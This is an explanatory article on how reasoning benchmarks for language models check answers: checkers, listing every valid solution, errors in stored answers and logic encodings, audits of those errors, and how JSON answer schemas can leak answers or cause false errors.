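The chance of guessing a numerical answer isn't fixed, because it depends on which numbers are likely. A model may also know or guess a formula without being able to do the underlying work. *MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck et al., 2025) gives an example from a mathematics olympiad. The task is to write the numbers 1 to n² on an n × n board with as few "uphill paths" as possible, where a path starts at a number smaller than all its neighbours and always moves to a larger neighbour. The minimum is 2n(n − 1) + 1, or 25 on a 4 × 4 board. Another benchmark, Omni-MATH, accepts this formula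 as the answer. *MathConstruct* instead gives the model the minimum of 25 and asks for a board that achieves it, which is much harder.

### Listing every valid answer

If a problem has several solutions, a benchmark can store all of them. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) does this for some of its 44 generated tasks. It uses "well-posed" more loosely, to mean that a problem has at least one solution and that all its solutions are known. Its program generates an instance, computes all its solutions and skips it if there are none. Otherwise the program sends the problem to the model, extracts the answer and gives credit if it is one of the solutions. For tasks that should have one answer, a solver confirms that there is exactly one solution.

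One task is the queens problem, on boards from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12. The smallest board has two solutions and the largest 14,200, so a computer can easily list them all. In matrix multiplication, different orders of multiplying can tie for the lowest cost, so Srivastava and colleagues check whether the model's cost equals the lowest one. They compute the lowest cost with dynamic programming, which finds the best costs for short runs of matrices and uses them to calculate the best costs for longer runs.

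A list works only while it's reasonably short. It also has to be complete, because a program that misses one solution will mark a correct reply wrong.

The guarantees look weaker for tasks that ask a model to continue a number sequence. Srivastava and colleagues prove that the next term is unique given the type of sequence, but a model that sees only the numbers has to infer the type. Their generator accepts geometric sequences with as few as four terms, and 1, 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, by doubling, or with 15, because the cubic formula (n³ + 5n + 6)/6 gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 15 for n = 0 to 4. Most people and most models would answer 16, but this relies on a shared idea of which rule is natural. For more complex patterns, the generator includes a step to reject ambiguous continuations, which can help only if it compares all the rules a reader might reasonably think of.

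### Testing the answer against the rules

The remaining option is to use a *checker*, which tests whether the model's reply obeys the rules of the problem and needs no stored answer. For the three houses, it would confirm that each name, drink and hobby appears once and that the grid satisfies all six clues. If clue 4 were missing, it would accept any of the twelve grids.

Such a test often takes far less work than solving the problem. One problem from Balunović and colleagues is to find a number that begins with 8 and becomes one eighth as large when that 8 moves to the end. One answer is 8101265822784. Moving the 8 gives 1012658227848, and a single multiplication by 8 gives back the original number, which confirms the answer.

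Finding it takes more thought. Suppose that k digits follow the leading 8, and call the number they form R. The original number is 8 × 10ᵏ + R, and moving the 8 to the end gives 10R + 8. The condition is therefore

8 × (10R + 8) = 8 × 10ᵏ + R,

which simplifies to 79R = 8 × (10ᵏ − 8). So 10ᵏ − 8 must be divisible by 79, and the smallest k for which this holds is 12. Someone who missed the algebra and tried every number beginning with 8 in order would test about 212 billion of them before reaching the answer.

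The same example shows why a single stored answer isn't enough. Writing the 13 digits twice in a row gives another valid number, writing them three times gives a third, and so on without end. The problem asks for any one valid number, so each of these is correct.

Balunović and colleagues built their benchmark from problems whose answers are harder to find than to check. They read about 3,500 competition problems, selected 158 in which the main difficulty is constructing some object, and kept 126 after review. Each problem is a Python file with a text template, its parameters, a checker and a generator for variations. If the original problem is to prove that infinitely many objects exist, the adapted version is to find a certain number of them. For problems about a maximum or minimum, the adapted version usually gives the best value, and the task is to construct an object that reaches it.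 This helps because checking that an object is valid can be easy even when checking that it's the best one isn't. Writing the adapted problem still requires knowing the best value, from a proof or a solver.

In one problem, the model has to find an n × n matrix with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and a rank of at most 3. (The rank is the size of the largest group of rows in which no row can be built by adding up multiples of the other rows in the group.) One solution puts (i − j)² in row i and column j, which for n = 4 gives:

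| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The formula expands to i² − 2ij + j², a sum of three terms that each have rank 1, so the rank can't exceed 3 for any n. Multiplying the matrix by any positive number gives another solution. The checker tests the dimensions, the diagonal, the other cells and the rank.

A checker is a program, so it can have bugs. The code for this one, as printed in the paper's appendix, tests whether *every* cell is positive, including those on the diagonal. Since the diagonal must be zero, it would reject every correct matrix. The code that graded the models presumably differs, because Balunović and colleagues' unit tests confirm that their own solutions pass. They admit that it is harder to make sure a checker never accepts a wrong answer, since no set of tests can cover them all. This checker also computes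 the rank with rounded numbers, so a matrix that narrowly misses the condition could pass.

A checker with no bugs can still be too easy to satisfy. With n = 3, no matrix has a rank above 3, so any positive numbers off the diagonal will pass. The study therefore generally excluded such trivial sizes and used larger ones for this problem. It also reports how often a model solves *all* variations of a problem, which makes lucky answers less likely to count. The best model in the study, o3-mini, averaged 53.8% accuracy but solved every variation of only 34.9% of the problems. Even with these precautions, an answer can satisfy the rules without the intended reasoning.

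### Checking one move at a time

Exact match can be a poor fit even for a problem with a single solution, if the model replies with the steps to reach it. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) takes its 300 puzzles, 15 from each of 20 kinds, from a collection of 62,231 puzzles of 94 kinds. A SAT-based solver confirmed that each puzzle has exactly one solution. The model replies with moves, such as a left click on a certain cell. Different orders of moves can produce the same finished board, so a program plays the moves and checks the board.

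The program can also check the board at each move. It looks for broken rules, makes the move, looks for new violations, and then tests whether the puzzle is complete. Each kind of puzzle has its own ordered list of rules, with local ones first. In Nurikabe, where the player shades cells around numbered islands, one local rule is that shaded cells may not form a 2 × 2 square. The program can name the broken rule and highlight the cells, so a model can get a signal after each move. This makes the program useful for training as well as testing.

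A move can pass all these tests and still be wrong. Suppose a model begins the three-house puzzle by putting Peter in house 2. No clue mentions Peter, so a checker that looks only at the filled cells finds nothing wrong. But Arnold then has to live in house 3 and Eric in house 1, which puts the milk in house 1 and leaves no house to its left for the cook. To reject the first move, the checker would need to work out its consequences, which is part of a solver's job. In Waugh's system, a complete but wrong board still fails the final test, however many of its moves passed.

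Access to a checker can also change what the benchmark measures. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting solved 20.2% when it had to send all its moves at once, and 56.0% when it could make moves, have them checked and correct its mistakes. Feedback may not account for all of the improvement, because about 35% of the model's single-reply requests in the full test failed before it answered, apparently due to a time limit. Balunović and colleagues found a smaller gain with o3-mini, whose accuracy rose from 53.8% to 65.1% when it received feedback from the checker on what was wrong with its answers.

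## Why are stored answers sometimes wrong, and how are the errors found?

A solver works from an encoding of the problem, while the model is given the problem in words. If the two don't match, the solver can work correctly and still produce a wrong reference answer. The scorer will then reject correct answers to the problem as worded.

### One missing condition

The formula that Lin and colleagues print for clue 4 of the three-house puzzle covers only houses 1 and 2. The cook can therefore live in house 3, and four grids satisfy the clues instead of one.

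Clue 6 leaves the milk in house 1 or house 3. Suppose it is in house 3, with Eric. Arnold is then in house 2 and Peter in house 1. The cook can't be in house 1, because house 2 has water, but can be in house 2 or, thanks to the gap in the formula, in house 3. Now suppose that Eric and the milk are in house 1. Neither of the other houses has milk, so only house 3 can have the cook, and Arnold and Peter can take houses 2 and 3 in either order. The photographer can't live in house 1, which settles the other hobbies in every case. The four grids are:

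| House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Peter, tea, gardening | Arnold, water, cooking | Eric, milk, photography |
| Peter, tea, gardening | Arnold, water, photography | Eric, milk, cooking |
| Eric, milk, gardening | Arnold, water, photography | Peter, tea, cooking |
| Eric, milk, gardening | Peter, tea, photography | Arnold, water, cooking |

Only the first obeys the clue as printed. The extra condition in Lin and colleagues' footnote, about the last house, removes the other three.

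The damage from such a slip depends on where the stored answer comes from. ZebraLogic's generator starts from a finished grid. If its code had this gap, the SAT solver would find extra grids and unneeded clues would stay in the puzzle, but the stored grid would still be right. A benchmark that starts from the text and stores the first grid its solver finds could store any of the four grids.

At least a count of the solutions would expose this mistake. Other mistakes leave exactly one grid:

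| Mistake in the encoding | Grids that fit | Is the right grid among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Clue 4 doesn't cover the last house | 4 | yes |
| Clue 4 becomes "somewhere to the left" | 3 | yes |
| Clue 6 loses its "not" | 2 | no |
| Clue 1 loses its "not" | 1 | no |
| Clue 3 loses its "not" | 1 | no |

If clue 1 is missing its "not", the solver returns a single grid with Arnold in house 1 and Peter in house 2, and nothing about that result looks suspicious.

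### Translations into logic

Mistakes like these are common in benchmarks that pair ordinary sentences with formulas. FOLIO, one of the most widely used, consists of short stories and conclusions, with each conclusion labelled as following from the story, contradicting it or being left open by it. Each sentence also has a translation into first-order logic, a formal language with terms such as "for all", "there exists" and "not". In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked all 275 entries of FOLIO's validation set and judged the formulas wrong in 117 of them, or 42.5%. Of these entries, 29 had errors of form, such as an unbalanced bracket or a misspelt name, and the other 88 had well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning.

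That figure is for entries rather than sentences. Of the 275 entries, 73 are stories with about six sentences each, and one bad sentence makes the entry wrong. If every faulty entry has one faulty sentence, about 18% of the sentences are wrong. The two reviewers, both trained in logic, initially disagreed about the correctness of 9.1% of the entries and settled these by discussion, so another pair might arrive at a somewhat different total. The reviewers also corrected 17 labels, or 8.4% of the 202 conclusions, a much lower error rate than for the formulas.

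They also checked 100 test items from MALLS, a larger collection that GPT-4 generated, and found 42 wrong formulas. One sentence states that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. The stored formula reverses the implication, so it means that every relaxing vacation includes both. A model that translates the sentence correctly is therefore marked wrong.

Stored answers are sometimes wrong because the English is ambiguous. "Some pets are not mammals" can mean at least one pet or at least two, and FOLIO's formulas use one reading in some places and the other elsewhere. Brunello and colleagues counted 49 FOLIO entries with more than one defensible translation, and the benchmark stores only one for each.

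Formal mathematics has the same problem, even though a proof checker examines every proof. *Ground False* reports an audit of 367 theorem statements from ProofNet, a benchmark for the proof checker Lean. Of these, 104 are false as written, and another 100 don't match the mathematics they are supposed to express. *Faults in our Formal Benchmarks*, by Ammanmanchi and Bhat, describes several recurring defects, including omitted side conditions like the one missing from clue 4. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to compare that statement with the original.

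### Programs that apply written rules

Some benchmarks test whether a model can apply a written policy, such as a tax form or a set of baggage fees, to a particular case. Benchmark builders often turn the policy into code. Xiao and Cai audited nine of these benchmarks in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026). They traced stored answers back to the policy and the case, ran the benchmarks' own programs, and looked for identical prompts with different answers. They required each finding to include a concrete case and a comparison that isolated the fault. For some faults, they also graded the same saved replies from three models before and after correcting the faulty part.

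The simplest error is in RuleArena's tax problems. On one line of the tax form, the filer subtracts credits from tax and enters zero if the result is negative. The program that computes the stored answers doesn't change negative results to zero. In one case it subtracts $8,192 from $7,102, carries the negative result forward and ends with a refund of $387, whereas following the form gives $703 owed. Adding the missing step changes 27 of the 300 stored answers. A second program in the same release, which analyses the use of individual rules, includes the step.

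Regrading the same replies against the corrected answers raised scores by 5.0 percentage points for Haiku 5.5, 6.7 for GPT-6 Luna and 8.3 for Gemma 4 31B. Haiku's lead over Gemma shrank from 14 cases to four. Haiku also lost credit on one case, where it had reached the faulty stored amount through calculations that offset each other.

DeonticBench supplies a reference program in the logic language Prolog for each case, and in one of these programs two errors cancel out. In that case, Alice supports her father Bob, and the law allows a $2,000 exemption for each of them. The program has two ways of proving that Bob is a dependent, so it counts him twice, and it leaves Alice out. The total is still $4,000, and the final tax matches the stored answer. If Alice had a second dependent whom the program also counted twice, it would allow $8,000 instead of the correct $6,000.

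Comparing final answers can't reveal such a fault. Xiao and Cai found discrepancies in 20 of the 618 DeonticBench programs they screened, yet the official scorer accepts the output of all 618. These faults may not affect the benchmark's scores, but they matter to anyone who trains a model on the programs or runs them on new cases.

Rerunning the code that produced an answer doesn't necessarily reveal an error. The questions in OpenExempt are about how much of a debtor's property is safe from creditors. For one car worth $8,200, a stored intermediate answer puts the most a certain rule can protect at $4,450, while the stored final answer has the same rule protecting the full $8,200. Similar conflicts affect 33 of 100 records. When Xiao and Cai reran the code for the intermediate step, it produced exactly the published amounts, because the mistake is in the code. They don't claim to know which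 amount is legally correct.

Models also receive these intermediate amounts as solved steps in later problems. Xiao and Cai tested the effect of the amounts on 69 cases, adding assumptions that settled the correct answers. Haiku 5.5 got 50 cases right with the published amounts and 68 with corrected ones. The other two models' scores hardly changed. Without any intermediate amounts, all three models got all 69 right.

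In PolicyGuardBench, a model judges whether a summary of an AI agent's actions shows a policy violation. The benchmark has 279 groups of records with identical inputs but conflicting labels. The test set of its stricter release has 60 such groups. A model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt will be marked wrong on at least 61 of the 11,545 test records, because it can match only one of the conflicting labels in each group. The conflicts don't show which labels are wrong, and the summaries may have lost the details that distinguished one record from another.

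A stored answer can also be right but impossible to work out from the prompt. In one LegalBench question, the model must decide whether Alice owes $24,056 under a section of tax law. Under the full section, she does: 17,544 + 0.31 × (97,407 − 76,400) = 24,056.17. The excerpt in the prompt stops just before the rates, so a model can calculate the tax only if it has memorized them.

These findings don't provide an error rate for policy benchmarks in general. Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks whose data or code they could inspect. They checked some components completely and others only through selected cases, and they relied on language models for much of the comparison, without tax or legal experts. Some of the faults they found were in the scorers and did not affect the stored answers.

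### What wrong answers do to the scores

If a share e of the stored answers is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 1 − e, because it is marked wrong on exactly those questions. Before the correction, at least 27 of the 300 stored answers to RuleArena's tax problems (9%) were wrong, so such a model could score at most 91%. On ProofNet, a perfect prover could prove at most 263 of the 367 statements (72%), because the rest are false.

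A model that makes mistakes can exceed this ceiling by reproducing some of the wrong answers. If a is its accuracy on the questions with right stored answers, and c is the share of wrong stored answers that it matches, then

score = a(1 − e) + ce.

If 5% of a benchmark's stored answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95.0%, because it gets every sound question right and matches none of the wrong answers. A worse model that gets 98% of the sound questions right and matches half of the wrong answers scores higher, at 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 95.6%. Models can match wrong answers in practice too. Gemma 4 31B must have matched some, since it scored 66% against the original MALLS formulas, of which only 58% were right.

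Small gaps near the top of a leaderboard mean little unless someone has checked the questions that produce them. On 200 FOLIO examples, *HyperLogic* reports 86.0%, 85.0% and 84.5% for three frontier models, a spread of three questions. If those examples are mislabelled at the same rate as the validation set, about 17 of the 200 labels are wrong.

Wrong stored answers can also hide large differences between models. Brunello and colleagues tested three models on translating FOLIO's sentences into logic, and the models first scored 50.9%, 48.4% and 47.5%. After the corrections they scored 74.2%, 61.5% and 58.5%, so the gap between best and worst grew from 3.4 points to 15.7. Not all of the gain comes from better marking, because the models also got a corrected list of the terms to use in their formulas. But the strongest model gained the most, as one would expect if it had given more correct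 translations that didn't match the faulty originals.

### Small cases and second solvers

For a small problem, the easiest check is to compare the solver's result with a brute-force search of every possibility. HyperLogic, for example, uses exhaustive search on small problems as the standard for checking its other solvers. This comparison is good at finding bugs in the solver's search. But if the brute-force program uses the same encoding as the solver, it will reproduce any misread clue. It also can't find faults that appear only in large problems.

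To catch a misreading, someone has to encode the problem again from the prose alone, because anyone who looks at the first encoding may repeat its mistakes. For the three houses, a second author who compares house numbers finds one grid, while the printed formula for clue 4 allows four, and tracing the disagreement reveals the missing condition. The method fails when both authors misread the text in the same way. It can also miss that a text has two reasonable readings, since both authors may choose the same one.

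### Removing constraints one by one

A reviewer can also test an encoding one constraint at a time. HyperLogic's reviewers remove a constraint and check the situations this newly allows against the text. If the text permits one of them, the constraint was wrong to exclude it.

In the version of the puzzle where clue 1 is missing its "not", Arnold has to live in house 1. Removing that constraint allows one more grid, with Peter in house 1 and Arnold in house 2. This grid satisfies all six printed clues, so the constraint must be wrong.

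This test would miss the gap in clue 4. Removing the formula lets in eight more grids, but all of them violate the printed clue, so the formula seems correct. To find the gap, the reviewer needs the opposite check, which is to take each grid that the encoding allows and look for a sentence in the puzzle that it violates. The encoding allows the grid with Eric cooking in house 3, which clearly violates clue 4.

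HyperLogic uses both checks, and also requires every substantive statement in the text to have a matching part in the encoding or a note on why it needs none. This catches statements that were left out of the encoding, but not ones that were mistranslated. All of these checks depend on someone reading the text correctly. In a large problem, the reviewer can look at only a sample of the allowed situations and may miss one that reveals an error.

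### Proving that a problem is broken

Some defects can be proved. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asks AI agents to write software along with machine-checked proofs that it meets a list of specifications. The benchmark has 43 software projects and 2,705 specifications. Agents can also submit proofs that the benchmark is wrong, either because no program meets a specification, because several specifications contradict each other, or because the benchmark's own reference program fails. Lean checks the proof, and the researchers then compare the specification with the original software to decide how to fix it.

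One project includes a decoder for Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. One specification required the decoder to recognise "=" as padding. Another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character table, which includes "=", so no program can satisfy both. The specifications' reviewers had missed this contradiction, which the agent proved in a single line.

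During development, the method exposed 38 faulty specifications in nine projects. Of these, 17 lacked a necessary condition and 18 came from mistranslated definitions, though 16 of the mistranslations were in one project and some may share a cause. Four specifications failed only when a list of bits had too many ones for their count to fit into 64 bits, so tests on small cases would not find the error.

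A proof can settle whether a specification contains a contradiction, but many errors aren't contradictions. A specification can misstate the problem and still have a solution. The misread version of clue 1, for example, still gave a single grid. Ye and colleagues therefore still had people review the meaning of every specification.

Of the two auditors compared, Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 faults and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 found by both. If the two missed faults independently, the usual estimate of the total would be 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, which leaves about two undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because both auditors are likely to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones.

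### Using strong models to find suspicious answers

When several strong models agree with each other but disagree with the stored answer, the item is worth rechecking. Finding these items takes little extra work, since the models' replies usually exist already. Brunello and colleagues tested a related method in which a model judges each stored formula and people first review the ones it flags as wrong. Gemma 4 31B flagged only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas. In a simulation with a reviewer who never makes mistakes, making 90% of the set correct required reading about 20% of the entries in this order, compared with reading 76% in random order.

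The method can't find wrong stored answers that the models also give. If people check only the items that the models failed, it also biases scores in the models' favour, because each correction can only raise a score and any credit for matching a wrong answer stays. Xiao and Cai recomputed all 300 tax answers, including those that the models had matched, and so found the case where Haiku 5.5 had undeserved credit.

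A stored answer can be right even when several models agree on a different one. For 24 questions in ConditionalQA, a benchmark about policy documents, Xiao and Cai had three models read each case without seeing the stored answer or each other's judgments. They used the disagreements to guide their review but didn't treat agreement as proof of the correct answer.

### When two encodings agree

HyperLogic's construction gives unusually direct evidence on how far to trust agreement. Students with training in logic wrote 228 short problems in Chinese. Four AI agents then made them longer and harder. One planned the changes, two rewrote the background and the questions, and the fourth reviewed the result. None of the agents produced the answers, so the problems could be harder than the agents could solve. The process yielded 195 problems with 922 questions, and some of these went through further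 rounds to make a harder set of 100.

Two other agents, one running on GPT-5.6 Sol and the other on Claude Opus 5, then encoded each finished problem separately and ran solvers on their encodings. A human expert, helped by an AI assistant, compared both encodings with the problem's text, even where the answers agreed. The team released a problem only if the two encodings gave the same answer after this review.

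| What the expert found | Answers first agreed | Answers first disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Both encodings were right | 58.7% | 9.5% (only the notation differed) |
| One encoding needed correction | – | 81.1% |
| Both encodings needed correction | 27.0% | 5.3% |
| The text was ambiguous | 14.3% | 4.2% |

Disagreement between the two agents was a very good sign of error, since at least one encoding was faulty in 86.4% of those cases. But both encodings also needed correction on more than a quarter of the questions where the agents agreed, so agreement was weak evidence that an answer was right. If two encoders each misread one question in ten, independently of each other, both would be wrong on about one in a hundred. The two agents' mistakes were bound to overlap to some extent, because they read the same text, used the same modelling library, followed the same written instructions and probably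 learned from much of the same data.

The share of wrong answers among the agreeing pairs may be lower than 27.0%, because that figure counts faulty encodings, and a faulty encoding can still give the right answer, as the tax program did for Alice and Bob. *HyperLogic* acknowledges that shared misreadings may remain in the released problems even after the expert review.

### Mistakes in the audits themselves

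Auditors' code and judgments can also be wrong, so they sometimes report errors that aren't there. One proposed correction to ConditionalQA would have changed the answer from "yes" to "no" for a question about whether a certain person could become a deputy, because a court has to make the appointment. Xiao and Cai rejected it because needing a court's approval doesn't rule the person out.

Repairs can introduce new errors. Ye and colleagues' first attempt to fix the four specifications about long lists of bits was wrong, and the second auditor caught it. The team then proved that the reference program meets each of the project's seven repaired specifications. This is better evidence for a repair than showing that the old counterexample no longer works. In the corrected FOLIO data, the note on one story records the removal of brackets that a previous reviewer had added by mistake.

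Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, kept a record of what went wrong in their own work. Their audit covered five safety benchmarks and two small models. It changed the wording or the meaning of questions and measured whether the scores moved only when they should. They describe five types of failure:

- Some changes never reached the model. The researchers had updated one file that builds prompts, but the scorer used another, so on two benchmarks one type of edit had no effect at all.
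- On one benchmark, the code that extracts answers could read only 44% of a model's replies and counted the rest as wrong. Apparent changes in the model's behaviour were partly changes in how many replies the code could read.
- A model scored 0.99 on a test of social bias, which looked like near-perfect fairness. The code had treated the stereotyped sentences as the correct ones, so the score really meant a near-total preference for stereotypes.
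- The calculation of the error bars drew the original and edited questions separately, which broke the link between each question and its edited version.
- On another bias test, a model's answers didn't change when the people in the questions did. This could mean that the model was fair or that the test wasn't working, and the audit's measure couldn't distinguish the two.

The researchers introduced another bug while fixing the first problem. The new scorer looked for the two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. Usually neither was there, so it defaulted to the more common answer, and changes in wording seemed to have exactly zero effect. The final scores looked plausible, and they noticed the bug only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

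This was a single case study of one type of audit, so it can't show how common such failures are. Li and colleagues recommend that auditors publish a log of every failure, noting how each one appeared in the results, whether a repair caused it, and how much the numbers changed after the fix.

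## What should the answer schema ask for?

A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong because it wrote the string "3" where the scorer expected the number 3. Benchmark authors can prevent many of these errors with an answer schema that specifies the form of the reply. But a careless schema can give away part of the answer, or make the model commit to an answer before it has done any reasoning.

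### The keywords that benchmarks use

JSON Schema is a language for describing JSON data, and its schemas are themselves JSON. It has many keywords, but an answer schema rarely needs more than these:

- `type` sets the kind of value: a string (text), a number, an integer, a boolean (true or false), an array (a list), an object (a set of named fields) or null (no value).
- `properties` describes the fields of an object, and `required` lists the ones that a reply must include.
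- `enum` lists the permitted values.
- `minItems` and `maxItems` limit the length of an array, and `uniqueItems` forbids repeated entries.
- `additionalProperties`, when set to false, bans any field that the schema doesn't name.

By default, a schema accepts an empty object, or one whose only field is a misspelt "Huose 1". Adding `required` rules out missing fields, and banning extra fields rules out misspelt ones.

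### Two schemas for three houses

The first schema for the three-house puzzle has one object per house. It describes a house once, under `$defs`, and refers to that description three times.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "House 1": {"$ref": "#/$defs/house"},
    "House 2": {"$ref": "#/$defs/house"},
    "House 3": {"$ref": "#/$defs/house"}
  },
  "required": ["House 1", "House 2", "House 3"],
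  "additionalProperties": false,
  "$defs": {
    "house": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "Name":  {"type": "string", "enum": ["Arnold", "Eric", "Peter"]},
        "Drink": {"type": "string", "enum": ["milk", "tea", "water"]},
        "Hobby": {"type": "string", "enum": ["cooking", "gardening", "photography"]}
      },
      "required": ["Name", "Drink", "Hobby"],
      "additionalProperties": false
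    }
  }
}
```

This schema has nine cells with three permitted values each, so it allows 3⁹ = 19,683 replies, including one that puts Arnold in all three houses, drinking tea in each.

The second schema has one array per attribute, in house order:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "Name": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string", "enum": ["Arnold", "Eric", "Peter"]},
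      "minItems": 3, "maxItems": 3, "uniqueItems": true
    },
    "Drink": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string", "enum": ["milk", "tea", "water"]},
      "minItems": 3, "maxItems": 3, "uniqueItems": true
    },
    "Hobby": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string", "enum": ["cooking", "gardening", "photography"]},
      "minItems": 3, "maxItems": 3, "uniqueItems": true
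    }
  },
  "required": ["Name", "Drink", "Hobby"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Each array must now hold all three values in some order, so the permitted replies are exactly the 216 possible grids. Without `uniqueItems`, the second schema would also allow 19,683 replies.

A program that picks a permitted reply at random is right once in 19,683 tries with the first schema and once in 216 with the second. The puzzle's introduction includes the rule that each value occurs once, so a model that follows it when guessing has a 1 in 216 chance with either schema. The choice of schema matters more when the answer is short. If the question asked only for the three names in order, separate fields would allow 27 replies, while an array without repeats would allow only 6.

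The second schema can also help a model that isn't guessing. Suppose software enforces the schema while the model writes. The model has put Peter in house 1 and Arnold in house 2, but is about to write Arnold again. The schema now permits only Eric, so the model gives the right name despite its mistake. The first schema would let it repeat Arnold, and a reader would see that it had broken a rule of the puzzle.

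### What a schema gives away

The six clues never mention Peter, tea or gardening, but the puzzle's introduction does, so the schema's lists of permitted values give a solver no new information here. If the introduction left them out, a model that saw the schema would have an easier puzzle than one that didn't.

The order of the listed values can be a worse leak. A generator that copies them from the stored grid would print Peter, Arnold, Eric, which is the answer. Sorting the values alphabetically, as above, removes this risk.

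Array lengths can also leak part of the answer. The small Petri net from earlier can reach three markings. If a question asks for all of them and the schema sets both `minItems` and `maxItems` to 3, the model no longer has to determine whether it has found them all. The limits should come from the problem's rules, not from its answer.

Field names can even lay out the steps of the solution. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models fill in a schema with facts from a given text. For a question about whether two film directors have the same nationality, the schema has a list of directors, each with a name and a nationality, followed by a true-or-false field called "are_same_nationality". These fields break the question into looking up two facts and comparing them. That is reasonable in a test of extraction, but in a reasoning test it would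 give the model part of the plan.

### Put the reasoning before the answer

The order of fields in a JSON object matters when a language model writes it, even though programs that read JSON usually ignore the order. The model writes from left to right, so if the answer field comes before the reasoning field, the model has to answer before writing any reasoning, and the reasoning that follows can only justify that answer.

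This is especially awkward in the three-house puzzle. The first schema starts with house 1, but a solver works out that house's values (Peter, tea and gardening) last, by elimination, once houses 2 and 3 are full.

In a similar test on ZebraLogic puzzles, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave four small models part of a stronger model's reasoning and made them answer immediately. With none of that reasoning, all four had similarly low accuracy, including Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 61.9% of the puzzles when it could reason first. On average, the models first got a puzzle right when the supplied text contained 82.8% of the parts of the answer. That average fell to 37.7% when they could continue the reasoning themselves.

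Fields that come before the answer can also serve as intermediate reasoning steps. In the film example, the model has to write both nationalities before it answers whether they match, even though the "reasoning" field comes last.

Listing the reasoning field first in the schema doesn't always put it first in the reply, because companies that offer models through an API have their own ordering rules. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Structured outputs*, replies follow the order in the schema. According to Anthropic's page of the same name, all required fields come first and optional ones follow, so a required answer comes before optional reasoning even if the schema lists the reasoning first. Google's documentation once described alphabetical order as the default, according to a forum post, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?* Alphabetical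 order puts "answer" before "reasoning", although it would keep ZebraLogic's "reasoning" before "solution". The safest course is to make the reasoning field required, list it first, and check the order in some saved replies.

Many newer models reason before they begin the visible reply, and Anthropic doesn't apply the schema to that reasoning, so field order should matter much less for these models. Including a field for the model's step-by-step reasoning may also lead to a refusal, which needn't match the schema. Anthropic does allow requests for a short explanation, so an author who tests such models can ask for one or drop the field.

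### Choices that create false errors

Two replies can mean the same thing and still differ as JSON. The author can prevent most of these differences by settling a few decisions in the schema and the prompt.

| Decision | Replies that may mean the same | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| List order | ["Arnold", "Peter"] and ["Peter", "Arnold"] | Say whether order counts. If it doesn't, ask for alphabetical order or use one true-or-false field per item. |
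| Numbers as text | 42 and "42" | Declare counts and amounts as numbers. Keep text for codes and very long integers. |
| Units | 30 and "30 minutes" | Put the unit in the field name, as in `duration_minutes`, and ask for a bare number. |
| Rounding | 24056 and 24056.17 | State the number of decimals, or state a margin that the scorer accepts. |
| Nothing to report | null, [] and a missing field | Require the field. Use [] for "none" and null only for "unknown" or "does not apply". |
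| Counting | 2 and 3, both for the third house | State the first number, or use labels such as "House 3". |

Singh and colleagues compare arrays position by position. If a model leaves out the first of five items, the other four move up one place and earn no credit. They want this for receipts and timelines, but acknowledge that it is too harsh when the order has no meaning. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, instead have a language model match the items of the two lists before scoring them. That handles reordering but makes the score depend on a model's judgement again.

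If the schema declares an integer and a reply gives "42" in quotation marks, the reply breaks the schema, and Singh and colleagues then give zero for every value in it. Very long integers are an exception to the rule about numbers, because some software, including JavaScript's standard JSON reader, rounds integers above about 9 × 10¹⁵. The puzzle about moving an 8 to the end of a number has a 26-digit solution, so a correct answer sent as a number could become wrong before the scorer compares it.

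To handle rounding, Ferguson and colleagues specify a scoring method for each field of the schema, such as an exact match for identifiers and a margin of 0.1% for amounts. On a tax bill of $24,056, that margin is about $24 in either direction, so it would accept an answer that leaves off the cents, but also one with a $20 arithmetic error. In a reasoning test, the margin should be smaller than the effect of any mistake the question is meant to catch.

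Required fields also distinguish a missing field from null. When a field is optional, its absence could mean either that there was nothing to report or that the model omitted a value by mistake. When every field is required, a reply that lacks a field for which the stored answer has a value contains an omission, and a reply that gives a value where the stored answer is null contains a fabrication.

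Setting a minimum of 1 for house numbers catches only some of the errors from a model that counts from 0. The schema rejects a 0 for the first house, but a 1 or 2 for the second or third house looks like an ordinary wrong answer.

### Valid replies with wrong values

A reply can follow every rule of its schema and still be wrong, as most of the 19,683 replies above are. Singh and colleagues measured schema compliance and correctness separately for 21 models, or 20 on the meetings, with reasoning switched off where possible. Their *JSON pass rate* is the share of replies that software can read and that match the schema. Their *value accuracy* is the share of individual values that exactly equal the stored ones, and replies that fail the first test score zero.

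The questions come from Wikipedia passages, documents converted by text recognition, and meeting transcripts, all given to the models as text. For each source, the table shows the model with the highest value accuracy.

| Source | Questions | Best model | JSON pass rate | Value accuracy | Replies with every value right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
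| Documents | 209 | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Meetings | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | at most 0.9% |

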